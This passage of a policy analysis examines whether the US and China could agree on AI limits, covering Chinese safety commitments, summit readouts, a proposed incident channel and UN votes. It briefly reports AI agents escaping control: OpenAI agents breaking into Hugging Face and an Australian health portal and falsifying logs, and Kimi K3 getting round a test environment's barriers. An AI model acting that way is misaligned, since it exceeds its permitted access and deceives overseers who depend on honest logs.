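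Chinese developers also argue that open weights are good for security because defenders can inspect and adapt the models. One good example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 to study the attack because the more restricted American models were less useful. But attackers can adapt open models too. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

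Releasing models openly makes China look less like a country in a secret race, but it would make an agreement more difficult. If China signed, its companies would have to give up open release, their main way of winning users abroad. The government would also lose the ability to offer open models to developing countries, where its diplomats present them as an alternative to American ones.

As Chinese companies move to Huawei's chips, the United States will gradually lose influence over how they train AI models. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, run into persistent faults and gone back to Nvidia for training, while still using Huawei chips to run finished models. Running a model is easier than training one, so Chinese companies are moving that work first. While they train mainly on Nvidia chips, the United States can offer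 or withhold chips they need. Once Huawei's chips are good enough for training, China will gain less from access to American chips, and inspectors will depend more on Huawei's records to learn where the chips went.

### What Chinese companies have promised about safety

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, to publish their plans by the next summit, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below that level. If kept in full, these promises would limit capability, though each company would set its own limit. Zhipu had not published a plan when the deadline passed in February 2025.

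In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers and be more open about how they manage risks. These promises have wider support than Zhipu's separate promises, but they include no rule for when a company must stop.

The most detailed Chinese document is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published it in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. It sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which no developer should cross, for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that copies itself. The laboratory then tested leading Chinese and foreign models and found that some had crossed yellow lines but none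 had crossed a red one.

No company has to use this framework, and nobody would punish Zhipu for breaking its Seoul promise. American companies' safety policies are also largely voluntary, but several companies have published the thresholds at which they are supposed to stop. Still, the Shanghai work gives Chinese scientists a vocabulary of thresholds close to the one their Western colleagues use, and negotiators would need a shared vocabulary before they could agree on where to stop.

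### What Beijing says it wants

President Xi set out the official position in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. According to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), he called for openness, secure and controllable AI, respect for different civilisations, and better global governance. His specific offers were about access to AI and included 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also said that AI should "always remain under human control", and Mint reported that he used nearly the same words in Washington in September.

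"Human control" could mean that an official approves each missile launch, that a user can overrule an agent, or that nobody builds a system too capable to control. Only the third would limit capability, and Xi has not said that this is what he means.

In the same July speech, according to Mint, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of other countries. This was a fairly clear reference to American chip controls. Chinese officials regard the controls as an attempt to hold China back, and their objection applies to any plan that combines restraint with a chip embargo.

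The third part of the position is a central role for the United Nations. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for sovereign equality and for protecting every country's right to develop AI at the UN in September 2025 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI does not belong exclusively to the major countries (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026).

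These principles fit badly with a pact in which two powers set a limit and press everyone else to accept it. China would have to help the United States tell Brazil or India which models they may train. It might do so if it feared the alternative enough. It has accepted a similar contradiction over nuclear weapons since 1992. China also deals with the United States directly when that suits it. On 28 September 2026 the spokesperson Guo Jiakun called talks with the United States an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, while repeating that the UN should be at the centre, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

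### The reply to calls for a slowdown

China's government has never directly said whether it would slow down. In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Guo first responded two days later, telling reporters that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

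Bloomberg then asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs to clarify. The ministry's written reply is in its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026). Guo said AI's rapid development made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and pointed to the new safety framework released the day before. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also reports his view that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone.

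This reply was milder than the first. Guo accepted that AI could escape control and that its speed made safeguards more urgent, but he neither endorsed nor rejected a slower pace. Mint reports that before Xi's visit, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Guo had not stated so definite a position. His government may well not intend to slow down, but it has kept the option of stating a different position later.

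Others in Beijing were blunter. Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", and the commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly on AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A few days later, Global Times argued in *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* that the risks were real and the two countries should come under a common safety framework. Like American opponents of a slowdown, it accused the companies of regulatory capture.

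Chinese specialists are less hostile to an AI slowdown than the official line suggests. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, find that people in China's technology and policy circles are sceptical of the idea but do not reject it outright, much like their American counterparts. Some of the scepticism comes from trailing American companies. Engineers at Chinese companies told Mint that an existential threat seemed distant when they were still months or more behind. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab said that people at American companies may see more dangerous things. If she is right, Chinese views could change quickly as Chinese models improve. Chinese developers had a warning from one of their own models in August 2026, when Kimi K3 got round the barriers of a British government test environment.

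### A warning in the Party's journal

The clearest sign of change is an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, which officials read for guidance on the Party's thinking. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), published on 16 November under the name Qing Yuan, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and could even threaten human survival.

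Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to a post by jacquesthibs. The post also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

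The idea was not new in Beijing. Since 2024, the cyberspace regulator had written about AI competing with humans for control, and an expert commentary on its website mentioned threats to human survival. In January 2026 the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, printed a conversation with the AI scientist Zeng Yi under the headline *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why is the whole world paying attention to superintelligence?"). In November, the rank of the publication and the timing of the danger changed. The regulators had described a possible future danger, while Qing Yuan writes that the first signs are already here. Qiushi's website printed the passage again on 27 November, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors apparently still stood by it.

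But the warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan gives more space to deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, and poor countries' lack of access to AI, and blames "certain countries" for export controls that destroy trust. Qing Yuan's proposals are modest. Governments would draw red lines and keep AI under human control, but leave industry room to experiment and not impose a single regulatory model. They would start with subjects that aren't sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

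*Governing AI before it governs us* (Jia and Wang, 2026), an opinion piece in the state-run China Daily, suggests starting with technical safety standards, because states can agree on them despite their political differences. Knight and Singer propose something similar from the American side. Safety standards would be a more useful start than cooperation on weather forecasts, which might build some trust but would teach the two governments nothing about checking each other's data centres.

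Planned legislation is the other sign of movement. According to the news site ifeng, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The standards could cover training, which the registration rules leave out, if "whole life cycle" includes it. But the State Council put an AI law on its agenda in 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from the 2025 list, so the promise deserves limited weight until a draft appears.

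### Whether the concern is sincere

Sceptics can explain all of this without assuming that China fears AI. China is behind, so it gains if the leader slows down. Talk of human control commits China to nothing, and praise for the UN wins it friends in poorer countries. In September, Chen, the security minister, listed six main risks from AI and put the Party's political security first, according to Vesti's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект*. The others included foreign spying and export restrictions, and none was clearly about AI escaping human control. The models he named as dangerous were American, from Anthropic and OpenAI.

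China's response in September suggests that its government does not talk about safety mainly to slow the Americans down. The heads of three leading American companies had just asked for a slower pace, and President Trump was under pressure to respond. Beijing could have welcomed the slowdown, rejected the chip controls and left Trump to explain his refusal. Instead, Guo complained about fear-mongering. Chinese officials may have worried that praising a slowdown would oblige them to join it. That would make them reluctant to slow down themselves, which is different from using safety as a trick.

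There is also evidence that some of the concern is real. Chinese regulators wrote about loss of control in documents for Chinese companies two years before Amodei's essay, when they had little to gain abroad by doing so. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Sheehan pointed out that a technical advisory committee has published guidance that is frank about the weaknesses of Chinese models. A propagandist would have no reason to publicize those weaknesses. Chinese and American participants in unofficial talks have discussed loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks. One of the Chinese participants, writing for Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, reports that many experts on both sides share similar concerns.

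The Party also has its own reason to fear uncontrollable AI. It has spent decades making sure that no company, army or religious movement in China can act independently of it, and it is unlikely to tolerate AI that could. Chinese leaders worry about what such AI, or foreigners who control it, might do to their government. This concern can be sincere even though it differs from Amodei's, which is about what an authoritarian government might do with very powerful AI. An agreement to keep AI below a dangerous level would address both concerns without requiring either side to accept the other's reasons.

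### From rules at home to limits from abroad

China's domestic rules are good evidence that its government can restrain its AI companies and is willing to do so for reasons it cares about. Keeping their chatbots politically acceptable is a real burden on Chinese developers. This counters a common American claim that China would never burden its industry while the United States was ahead.

China's AI rules are poor evidence that it would accept limits from outside. Registration gives the Party more control over companies, but foreign inspectors would reduce its control over its own territory. Chinese officials write the rules and can relax them whenever they slow the industry too much. A treaty would take away that freedom, which Beijing's emphasis on sovereignty suggests it values highly. An agreement would also have to govern training, whereas the rules govern services.

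China's record on chemical weapons is a better guide to what it might accept. China was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, and has since admitted international inspectors to its chemical plants hundreds of times. So Chinese leaders don't object to foreign inspectors on principle. But chemical plants weren't central to China's competition with the United States, China wasn't trying to catch up in nerve gas, and nearly every other major country accepted the same inspections.

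Beijing could give stronger evidence with little effort. It could require Chinese companies to report their largest training runs to the regulator, which would create domestic records that inspectors would later need. It could also invite testers from foreign governments to examine a Chinese model before its release. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 only after Moonshot had published it.

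## What the two governments have agreed with each other

The United States and China have agreed three times to hold talks on AI, in November 2023, May 2026 and September 2026. They have also promised to set up a channel for AI emergencies and have said, in different ways, that humans should keep control of some military decisions. Nearly all of this falls on the first two steps of the six-step scale for grading commitments, and one pair of texts from September comes close to the third.

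### One meeting in Geneva

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to the first talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China-US Focus noted that the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement. The Chinese government described an "in-depth, professional and constructive" exchange about the risks of AI and how to govern it, and said that the United Nations should be the main channel for global rules. The Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry.

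Knight and Singer blame mismatched delegations for the failure of these talks, but the two governments also seem to have wanted different things. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. China saw them more as one pillar of a steadier relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change. With that aim, China could count a meeting as a success just for taking place.

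Beijing called Geneva the first meeting of the dialogue, but no second meeting followed before Biden left office. By agreeing to talk and meeting once, the two governments had taken only the first step.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement belongs on the second step. It did require some movement from China. The United States had made a similar promise in its 2022 nuclear policy review, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it, which China did in Lima.

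China probably gave up little by making this promise, since there was no sign that it had planned to let a machine launch its missiles. Outsiders can't check whether the promise is kept, because satellite images can't show what part software plays in a command centre. The promise also covers only the final decision, so a president could keep it while relying entirely on AI to tell him whether an attack was under way.

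### Three summits, two sets of accounts

Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025 and mostly discussed trade. They met three more times between January and November 2026. Each government usually publishes its own account, or readout, after a summit, and the two sides' main readouts overlap on AI only in September.

| Summit | In both written accounts | In one | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
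| Beijing, May | Nothing on AI | Nothing on AI | A dialogue on AI (both sides); a protocol to keep models from non-state actors (US) |
| Washington, September | A dialogue, with a session in or by November; an incident channel | Agreement to use the term "super intelligence" (US) | Possible protocols on uncontrollable agents and on weapons (US) |
| Shenzhen, November | Nothing, as the US account did not appear alongside China's | More cooperation on AI; AI to stay under human control (China) | Humans to be involved in military decisions (US); "joint guardrails" (US) |

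After the Beijing summit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covered 200 Boeing aircraft, $17 billion a year in farm purchases and the import of American poultry, but not AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) listed eight areas in which the two countries would have more exchanges, including tourism and agriculture, but did not mention AI.

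The agreement to start a dialogue therefore became public through officials' remarks. Bessent told CNBC during the summit that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". According to The Standard, he said they would set up a protocol, particularly to stop non-state actors from getting hold of powerful models. Five days later, on 19 May, Xinhua reported that the Chinese foreign ministry had confirmed the dialogue. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance but did not mention a protocol, so the two governments had apparently not yet agreed on what to discuss.

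In May, the two governments created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. They did not create a board for AI, and the Board of Trade does not cover it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* suggests that limiting the trade board to "non-sensitive goods" kept AI, advanced chips and export controls out of its discussions.

### What they wrote down in September

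AI came up again on 20 September, when Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report on trade, mentions AI in one sentence at the end. But according to Berkowitz, Bessent focused in the preparatory talks on creating an incident channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that American officials announced the plan before the two presidents met.

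The US and Chinese governments each described the summit's outcome on AI in three sentences, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. They match almost word for word. Both governments say that a dialogue will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and that they agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Officials almost certainly negotiated this wording together, so it is stronger evidence of agreement than two loosely similar summaries would be.

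The two governments' accounts differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China promised it "in November 2026". The White House also reported that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China kept writing "AI", and its foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, which was a polite way of not agreeing. The name hardly matters, but the episode shows that when each side publishes its own text, one government can announce an agreement that the other does not confirm, without either breaking its word.

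The September texts fall just short of the third step, a joint written statement. They also do not reach the fourth, which requires a date and a responsible body. The dialogue was planned for a specific month but had no one in charge of it, and the channel had no date and no one in charge.

According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent said future talks could produce protocols for responding to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. These are the subjects closest to a limit on frontier AI, and neither government put them in writing.

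### How the incident channel is meant to work

The channel is meant to let one government quickly assure the other that a dangerous AI incident was an accident. But Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody knew which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. On 10 November Bessent still described it as a channel the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Since then, neither government appears to have published rules for it or said who would answer a call.

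In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its big AI companies report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then agree on a threshold for telling each other about incidents. They would also need technical staff, perhaps at their existing AI safety institutes or at new regulators.

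Domestic reporting rules have to come first, because a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. They would also have to require fast reporting. A California law passed in 2025 gave AI developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, with a shorter limit if people were in immediate danger. Fifteen days is reasonable for a regulator trying to learn from an accident, but far too long for a military commander trying to find out whether he is under attack.

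The experts who spoke to VOA would set the threshold in different places. Triolo expects one likely trigger to be an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That would cover the July 2026 escape, in which nearly 700 OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face's systems and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution in Washington, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The escape probably wouldn't meet that threshold. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would include unexpected behaviour during AI research as well as deliberate attacks that use AI, and would want anything that touches nuclear command systems reported quickly to both leaders.

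A low threshold would have required Washington to tell Beijing in July that a leading American company had lost control of its agents, even though the agents had apparently harmed nobody in China. A high threshold would let each side keep more of its companies' failures private, but officials who had never spoken might then have to make their first call in the middle of a crisis. The low threshold is probably better, provided the messages can be short.

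Warnings could be short if their only purpose were to stop an accident from looking like an attack. A useful warning would have to identify the system's activity so that the other side could recognise and block it, but it wouldn't need to explain how the model worked. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

US-Soviet agreements are a good model for the missing rules. In 1971 the two countries promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The 1963 agreement that created their hotline even specified the route of the cable. Washington and Beijing would need something similar for AI, with a definition of an incident clear enough for an official on night duty to apply.

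A bilateral channel would also leave out other countries. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal. The US government's agreements with China would not require it to warn Australia of such an incident.

### A hotline that nobody answered

China has shown it is willing to switch off a crisis channel. In August 2022, it suspended a military hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off the coast of South Carolina. The US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart immediately afterwards, but China declined the call. In November 2023, the two countries agreed to restore the hotline, but they have rarely used it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

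The problem was Beijing's unwillingness to talk when it was angry, not the equipment. It treated conversation as a favour it could withdraw, so the line was least available when the two sides most needed it. Chinese officials have also suspected that crisis channels encourage the United States to operate ships and aircraft closer to China by making a clash seem less likely.

That suspicion applies less to AI accidents. China has no patrols off California to match the American patrols near China, but its companies can lose control of an AI agent as easily as American ones can, so both governments would want the warnings. However, the officials who created the AI channel also run the trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could end it. The September summit extended the trade truce by only two months, to January 2027.

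In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent dialogue, not one convened only in a crisis. They draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such talks last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical out of them. The proposal is sensible, but China cancelled the maritime meetings too in August 2022, and the two sides did not hold another until April 2024. Holding regular meetings did not protect the talks from a political crisis, though it may have made the talks easier to restart.

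The two militaries are now trying again. On 2 and 3 November 2026, a Crisis Communication and Crisis Prevention Working Group held its first meeting in Washington. Cynthia Karras, a Pentagon official responsible for China policy, represented the United States, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei represented the Chinese military. According to UA.News, the Pentagon said they had discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information promptly, but it gave no details of any agreement. China says the two sides are also completing a memorandum on crisis communication.

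AI does not seem to have been on the agenda, but the group could matter for AI accidents. If an escaped AI agent got into a military network, soldiers would probably notice first and might mistake it for an attack. For now, the talks belong on the first step. A signed memorandum naming the responsible offices could move them to the fourth, although it would cover military crises in general. A first meeting is weak evidence that this will happen, since the two militaries also held the first meeting of a Crisis Communications Working Group in October 2020.

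### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. China still described the discussions as "positive and constructive" and said both sides had pledged more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The United States had not published its own account when NDTV reported this. According to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, the Chinese account said Xi called for better communication and coordination to prevent security risks from AI and to keep it under human control at all times. He had said much the same in Washington in September.

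Bessent described the most specific result in a CNBC interview on 20 November, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The agreement covers more than nuclear weapons, but its absence from those statements makes it weaker than the Lima statement, which appeared in both governments' accounts.

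It is also unclear what Bessent meant. According to The Straits Times, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These promises are very different. Warships in both navies carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without human approval, which the first promise, taken literally, would forbid. The second would allow it, along with drones that choose their own targets, as long as a person had ordered the operation.

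The second version is more plausible, and it would require almost no change from either military, because commanders don't want a computer to start a war without them. It is harder to ensure that the person understands the decision, since an officer who approved an AI's plan after ten seconds would still be "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations.

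Trump announced a third result at the White House the same day. "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails," he said, because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. A day earlier, he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI. The two statements are compatible, since a deal between two countries isn't a global rule. He also had domestic reasons to sound active, including a series of technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

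Both American claims belong on the second step. China has called for keeping AI under human control, which is consistent with both claims but doesn't confirm either.

### The session promised for November

Nine days before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. This was the most useful proposal anyone had made for the dialogue, and it is close to what Knight and Singer recommend.

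It is unclear whether the session took place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Washington may count that as the promised exchange. But China's account, as reported, describes a pledge of further cooperation rather than a meeting of the dialogue, and Bessent's reported remarks afterwards did not mention testing methods. If officials held a separate session, neither government seems to have said who attended or what they discussed. The deadline was the only part of the September agreement that outsiders could easily check, and by early December they could not tell whether the two governments had met it.

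### Real movement or free promises

The two governments have arguably shifted on AI. It was missing from their main written accounts in May, but four months later they published nearly identical sentences about it. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" before the September summit, but by late November he was promising joint guardrails. China also kept talking. Its leader warmly welcomed Trump in November 2026, two days after a new American chip rule, whereas China had cut off military contacts after Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. The cases aren't equal, because Taiwan matters more to Beijing than chips do, but the contrast is still encouraging.

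Supporters of a cautious approach would add that quick results were never likely. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September outcome might be close to the most that the relationship allows, VOA reported. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe that it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* estimates that the process will take at least one to two years, since each country needs institutions that can define risk thresholds and speak with authority. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favour a modest exchange of technical practice instead of an arms-control negotiation, and would exclude export controls and open-source policy.

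Chinese specialists have similar expectations. One scholar quoted by AI Safety China called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and preferred narrow subjects, such as technical exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises. Tsinghua CISS considers misuse by non-state actors, a risk Bessent also stressed in May, the most promising place to start.

Sceptics argue that neither side has had to sacrifice anything. No company has had to report an accident or stop a training run because of these agreements, and no army has given up a weapon. Both leaders still benefited, since Trump could say that he was dealing with the dangers of AI and Xi could appear as the equal of an American president. The two governments agreed to talk about AI in November 2023, and three years later they were still setting up a dialogue about it.

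The sceptics are right about what has happened so far. The supporters may be right about what it could lead to, but on their two-year timetable the process would not finish until the autumn of 2028, by which time companies will probably have released several more generations of models. Even a successful exchange, if modest, would not limit how capable those models become.

The incident channel is the part most likely to require a sacrifice from either government. The first time a government uses it to admit that one of its own companies has lost control of an AI, it will give its rival embarrassing and possibly useful information. Doing so would show more commitment than any of the statements so far.

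### The G20 in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. As early as July, the US was preparing for the summit largely as a setting for that meeting, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026). By 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced anything on AI for the summit.

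The two governments could improve on this record with a single joint text that named an office in each capital to run the incident channel, defined an incident and set a date for a first test call. An AI agreement between them would then reach the fourth step for the first time, without requiring either country to slow its AI development.

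## What each government has signed or refused in wider forums

The United States and China have faced decisions about AI in large international meetings much more often than in talks with each other. Since 2023, both have had to choose whether to sign summit declarations, vote for United Nations resolutions and join new bodies. Lists of signatories and votes record most of these choices, so they are easier to check than the two presidents' private talks.

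| Text or vote | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement on AI safety, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Military AI conference, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Military AI conference, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
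| Military AI conference, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Proposed it | Co-sponsored |
| UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Proposed it |
| Creation of the UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | Adopted without a vote | Adopted without a vote |
| Appointment of the panel's members, February 2026 | Against | For |
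| UN votes on autonomous weapons, 2023, 2024 and 2025 | For, for, against | Abstained each time |
| UN votes on military AI, 2024 and 2025 | For, against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| UN vote on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Against | Not among the opponents |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Signed in 2024, not ratified | Not a signatory |

### Four summits

The Seoul summit came closer to setting a limit than Bletchley had. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to identify thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. The United States signed the statement. China sent officials to the ministers' session but did not sign, and gave no detailed public reason.

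The next summit, in Paris, did not take up the thresholds. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance came closest to explaining the American refusal when he warned in his speech there that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security. These reasons are nearly opposite, so a refusal alone doesn't show that a government wants fewer rules.

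A year later in New Delhi, the Trump administration again stood out for opposing centralised regulation, as Common Dreams (2026) reported on the eve of the final declaration. It then signed the declaration, as did China and more than 80 other countries. The declaration set out general aims and some voluntary schemes, and it did not require any signatory to change what its companies were doing. The administration seems to object more to international control of AI than to signing joint declarations.

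### Armed forces and autonomous weapons

The record on military AI is similar. At a conference in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a short call for responsible use. The following year in Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a somewhat fuller "blueprint for action". The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report, wrongly leaves China out of the 2023 agreement as well.

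In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Signing was still voluntary, but the principles were more specific than before. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and agreed to share information about how they oversee them, where national security allowed. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Other delegates blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, which might have put countries off signing any text.

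Autonomous weapons are the only subject on which diplomats have seriously tried to get both powers to accept binding AI rules. Once switched on, these weapons choose and attack targets without further human approval. In 2023, China abstained on the first resolution about them and the United States voted in favour, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The roll call for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) records the same two positions a year later. In December 2025, China abstained again, but the United States voted no, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi.

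The resolutions were not binding. The real negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. In September 2026 its expert group agreed on elements of possible rules but did not settle whether they would be legally binding. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. In November the members met in Geneva to decide what to do with it. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reported that the United States proposed spending five years drafting non-binding guidelines.

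Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons quickly. Instead, the conference agreed to two more years of work towards regulations that may be optional, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The article lists the United States, Israel and Russia among the opponents. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of a report in The Guardian, blames Russia most. Russia held up the agenda on the first day, and diplomats said the Americans were reluctant to accept a binding treaty but had at least looked for a compromise.

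The same account lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Despite its three abstentions, this is consistent with China's long-standing position that it could support a ban on some autonomous weapons. The definition it first set out in 2018 is very narrow, covering only weapons that, among other features, nobody could stop after launch and that kept learning and changing on their own. Few generals would want such a weapon, so a ban would barely constrain China. China may accept a binding rule on those terms, while the United States under Trump has resisted even that.

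The Geneva conference also shows the risk of negotiating a limit on frontier AI in a body that works by consensus. Russia has no frontier developer to restrain, but in such a body it can block an agreement that the United States and China both want.

In December 2025 the General Assembly voted for the first time on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 118 countries voted for human control and oversight, nine voted against and 44 abstained. The United States, Britain, France and Russia were among the nine. The United States had already promised China that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France had made similar promises. The resolution went further, covering the whole system of command and communications, including the computers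 that detect an attack and pass on warnings. A government could promise that a person would decide on a launch and still reject outside demands about everything that comes before that decision.

### What the UN has set up

In a rare exchange of support, the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI in 2024. The American resolution was about making AI safe and trustworthy, and the Chinese one was about helping poorer countries build up their own AI. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote. Neither applies to military AI or limits what anyone may build. The Chinese text also called for a non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase Beijing can quote against American chip controls.

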